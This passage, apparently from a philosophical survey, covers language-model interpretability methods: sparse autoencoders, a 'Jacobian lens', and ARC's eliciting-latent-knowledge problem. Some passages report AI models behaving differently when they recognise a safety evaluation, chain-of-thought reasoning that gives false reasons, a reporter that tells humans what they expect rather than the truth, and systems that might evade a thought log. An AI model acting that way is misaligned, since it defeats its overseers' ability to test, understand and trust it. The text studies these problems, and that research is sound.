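The labels are less reliable than this case suggests. Other bridges could also activate the Golden Gate unit. Just under half of the units seemed interpretable, and Claude did the interpreting. Only a little over half of London's 32 boroughs had their own unit. Another unit was active when the model was sycophantic, but Chalmers points out that people can flatter someone without thinking about flattery, or even having the concept. The unit might mark a trait of the model and have no content.

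The researcher therefore introduces her own concepts when she labels the features, after the autoencoder has finished. She has also assumed from the start that a good description of the activity uses few features at a time. If a network worked by combining thousands of weak influences, the autoencoder might still divide them into neat units, and she would no doubt label some of them.

### Reading off words and sentences

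Other methods turn activity directly into language. In a natural language autoencoder, one language model describes a pattern of activity in sentences, and another tries to rebuild the activity from the description. If the description omits something important, the second model should do badly. But a description could pass this test and still mislead a human reader, like the machine-only synonyms in the work on new words for machine concepts. Sentences also divide what they describe into subjects and predicates, and the activity may have no such parts.

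Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, read off single words instead. Their "Jacobian lens" measures what a pattern of activity would tend to make the model say, now or later. The researchers calculated how a tiny change in one layer would affect the final layer, and averaged the effect over many positions in a thousand pieces of text:

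*J = average of (change in final activity / change in this layer's activity)*

*word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × activity))*

Here *norm* rescales the activity, *W* is the model's own table that turns final activity into token scores, and *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities. Averaging matters because a pattern may lead to a word in one passage by accident. A pattern that favours "soccer" across many contexts is a better candidate for a representation of soccer.

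In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about an old painting while working out 3² − 2 in its head. The lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones, though neither word appeared in the output. In another test, they told the model to think of a sport. "Soccer" ranked highly in the lens just before the model gave it as the answer, and when they replaced the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby".

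They repeated the swap with fourteen kinds of things and counted how often the substitute was among the model's five most likely answers. They also measured each concept's pattern without the lens, by recording the model's activity while it was asked about that concept and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They then split this pattern into a part made of lens patterns and a remainder.

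| What the researchers swapped | Substitute reached the top five |
|---|---|
| The lens pattern | 88 per cent |
| The part of the separately measured pattern that the lens covers | 59 per cent |
| The remainder | 5 per cent |

The first result is unsurprising, since the lens picks out patterns that affect the model's output. Comparing the other two is more informative, because the part of the measured pattern that the lens covers had far more effect on the answer than the rest did, even though it made up only 6 or 7 per cent of the pattern's variation.

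Anthropic, where the work was done, asked outside experts to comment on it and published their replies together. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) highlight an experiment with a Spanish passage. When the researchers swapped the lens pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", the model identified the passage as French. It also gave "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" when asked for the local word for "hello", and named the franc instead of the peseta as the old currency. But when it was just continuing the passage, it kept writing in Spanish.

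This is some of the best evidence so far that a network has something like a concept in Evans's sense. One change altered the answers to three different questions, as we would expect if the same part recurs in several thoughts. The model must also have carried the information about the language in another form, which the swap did not change. An observer using only the lens would have missed this second form, which guided the writing.

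Gurnee and colleagues found the same division with parts of speech. When a passage called for an adjective, the model supplied one without the word "adjective" appearing in the lens. The word appeared only when they asked what part of speech would come next. The model may therefore still be using a distinction when the word for it is missing from the lens.

The lens also produces mostly noise in about the first third of the layers, and it covers only concepts that match a single token. Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's work on interpreting language models, repeated the main findings on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He says he is convinced that models store intermediate steps in a kind of working memory, and that the lens finds some of them. He also expects it to give many false positives and to miss things. For instance, many models split numbers into separate digits, so a model could represent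 twenty-two but have no single token for the lens to show.

He also considered a rival explanation of one result. A model asked to name the capital of the country that makes champagne may first identify France and then look up its capital. Or it may combine a general "Frenchness" with "capital city" and never represent the country as a separate step. On the second account, swapping the pattern for France should work about as well as swapping the one for Paris. Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the country worked significantly better in the relevant layers, which supports the first account. But on some of the Qwen prompts that Nanda examined, the two swaps worked about equally well.

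### Translator or simulator

Training a program to answer questions about another network's states might avoid all this labelling. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published a report on why this is hard, and called the problem "eliciting latent knowledge".

The main example in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is a vault with a diamond in it. One network, the predictor, forecasts what a camera in the vault will show after any sequence of actions. A second program, the reporter, has access to the predictor's internal states and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on cases simple enough that they can be sure of the answer.

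*Prizes for ELK proposals* distinguishes two strategies the reporter might learn. A direct translator finds the part of the predictor's states that concerns the diamond and translates it into human terms. A human simulator uses those states only to work out what the camera will show, then predicts what a person seeing the footage would conclude. Both give the right answer in every training case. But if a thief replaces the diamond with a photograph, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there.

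The human simulator in effect applies the crude form of charity that Lewis rejected. It attributes to the predictor whatever opinion we would have, regardless of what the predictor's states contain. It may also be the simpler of the two programs, and if so, training could well favour it.

A researcher could stage some thefts herself and label them correctly, even though the camera still shows a diamond. This would rule out a reporter that predicts what a fooled viewer would think, but not one that predicts what someone with the researcher's knowledge would think. That second reporter would still be wrong in cases that fool the researcher too.

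ARC's *ELK prize results* examines another proposal, rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. A human simulator always gives the same answer for the same video, whereas a direct translator's answers should change with what really happened, even when the video is the same. But a reporter can get the reward without translating anything. If a person watching a certain video would think it 95 per cent likely that the diamond is there, the reporter could answer "no" 5 per cent of the time, using the predictor's states as a source of random numbers. Its answers would then vary without depending on whether the diamond had been stolen.

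The same ambiguity affects a probe for truth. If people supply the labels, "true" and "what people would call true" fit every label equally well. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. We can't tell from the training answers alone which map a reporter has learned.

### What a thought log would need

Each existing method could supply only part of the thought log that Chalmers proposes. Causal tracing, the method used in the Eiffel Tower example, handles one fact at a time, which a researcher has to choose beforehand. Ordinary probes each have to be trained separately on cases where someone already knows the answer, so neither method could list a thought that nobody had anticipated.

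Sparse autoencoders are more open-ended. A researcher could run one alongside a language model and log every active unit as the model works. But the log would contain mostly concepts rather than propositions, so if "Greg", "Maria", "Italy" and "Chile" were all active, it wouldn't show who lived where. Feng and colleagues partly addressed this in 2024. They trained one probe to find names and another to find countries, then used a third to detect which name the model had bound to which country, so that the output was a proposition such as *Greg lives in Italy*. The method works only for kinds of proposition the researchers have set up in advance.

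Attitudes are even harder to identify, because most current methods address only states like belief. Extending a probe to goals would require examples in which someone already knew the network's goals.

Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in sentences that sometimes include goals and probabilities. Chalmers doubts that this reasoning can serve as a ready-made log. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that it often gives false reasons for the model's answer, and it probably leaves out a great deal as well. Chalmers still expects partial progress. He thinks a log would be useful for safety but would not guarantee it, since a sophisticated system might find ways to evade the log.

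### Whether the methods need behaviour first

Friedman and Duede argue that researchers throughout this programme are looking in the wrong place. These researchers usually start with a list of what a belief does and then look for an inner state that does it. On Herrmann and Levinstein's list, for example, the states must be mostly true, fit together, work the same way across different subjects and guide what the system does.

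However, other states might satisfy much of the same list. Philosophers distinguish believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as settled for the purpose of acting. Someone changing a light bulb may accept that the ladder is safe without quite believing it. If a fall could kill her, she may stop accepting it, though she has no new evidence about the ladder. Belief should respond to evidence, while acceptance may also change with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede think current probes are much too coarse to tell the two apart.

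They propose to begin by studying behaviour in many settings. For a language model, this would mean varying the kind of request, the earlier conversation, the tools it can use and even its training. They borrow an example from a 2017 neuroscience paper by Krakauer and colleagues. Some fish sense objects in the dark with a weak electric field, and researchers had studied their responses by applying signals to the whole fish. The researchers didn't learn that prey produce much narrower signals until they watched the fish catch prey. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed.

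This is a good argument against relying on a probe trained on one set of sentences, but a weaker one against probes in general, because a researcher can vary the context while probing the model. She could ask the model about the ladder when little depends on it and again when a life does, then compare the probe's readings. If the reading stayed the same while the advice changed, the state would look more like a belief. If the reading changed with the stakes, it would look more like acceptance. Friedman and Duede reply that designing such a dataset would be a research project in itself. They still support work on internal mechanisms, but want it checked against behaviour. The electric fish research supports that position, since researchers used the fish's behaviour to decide where to look but still had to look inside to find the filter.

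Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that researchers should examine how a model produces its answers. He argues that when a child passes a psychological test, we take this as a sign of understanding partly because we know that children's brains resemble those of adults. We have no such background knowledge about language models, which have learned from enormous amounts of text and might be sophisticated mimics. His example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof but was responding to unintended cues from the people around him.

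Clever Hans is evidence for both sides, though. People discovered the trick by changing the conditions, for example by having someone who didn't know the answer ask the question, and didn't need to examine the horse's brain. But that worked because Hans couldn't tell he was being tested. Gurnee and colleagues found that words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the lens when a model was undergoing a safety evaluation. When they removed the corresponding patterns, the model sometimes behaved maliciously in ways it hadn't before. A researcher who saw only the original behaviour would have thought the model's dispositions were better than they were, and varying the test scenarios might not have corrected her if the model recognised them all as tests.

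### Concepts that nobody was looking for

A more basic complaint is that these methods can find only concepts that people already have. This is largely true of probes. A researcher who trains a probe for "black" won't learn from it that the network's concept is "mine". She discovers her mistake only if the probe does badly and she thinks of something else to try. If the probe does well, she may have no reason to look for another concept.

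The Jacobian lens is also limited by its dictionary, which is the model's own list of tokens and so comes from human text. If a model had a concept with no word for it, the lens could at best show words that the concept's pattern happened to make more likely. Nanda's team may have found an example. While the Qwen model processed ambiguous sentences, the lens's readings included Chinese characters for "what does this mean", and the team found preliminary evidence that the corresponding patterns affected the processing. The phrase seems to be only the nearest available label for a step in interpreting the sentence.

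Sparse autoencoders best address the complaint, because researchers can use them without choosing a concept first. More than half of the units in Templeton and colleagues' study had no clear interpretation. Some of these may track distinctions that people don't make, and others may be accidents of how the autoencoder divided up the network's activity. Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that the contents of such networks are partly or even wholly alien, even though the networks are trained on human text. Training rewards a network for predicting text or pleasing users, and the distinctions that help it do this need not be the ones people make.

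They also set out what any theory of content for neural networks should do, and these requirements could help with units that nobody can label. Such a theory should distinguish content from mere correlation, explain how a state can be wrong, identify which states carry the content, and predict what will happen when someone changes them. Suppose unit 20,417 becomes active for certain contracts, recipes and chess games. If amplifying it changes the model's answers about all three in a regular way, and if the model makes characteristic mistakes when the unit is active in the wrong place, a researcher has good reason to think that the unit represents something. She can list it by number and predict its effects before she knows what to call it. To understand what it represents, she would have to study the contracts, recipes and games until she could pick out the next example herself, as the grandmasters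 did with AlphaZero's positions.
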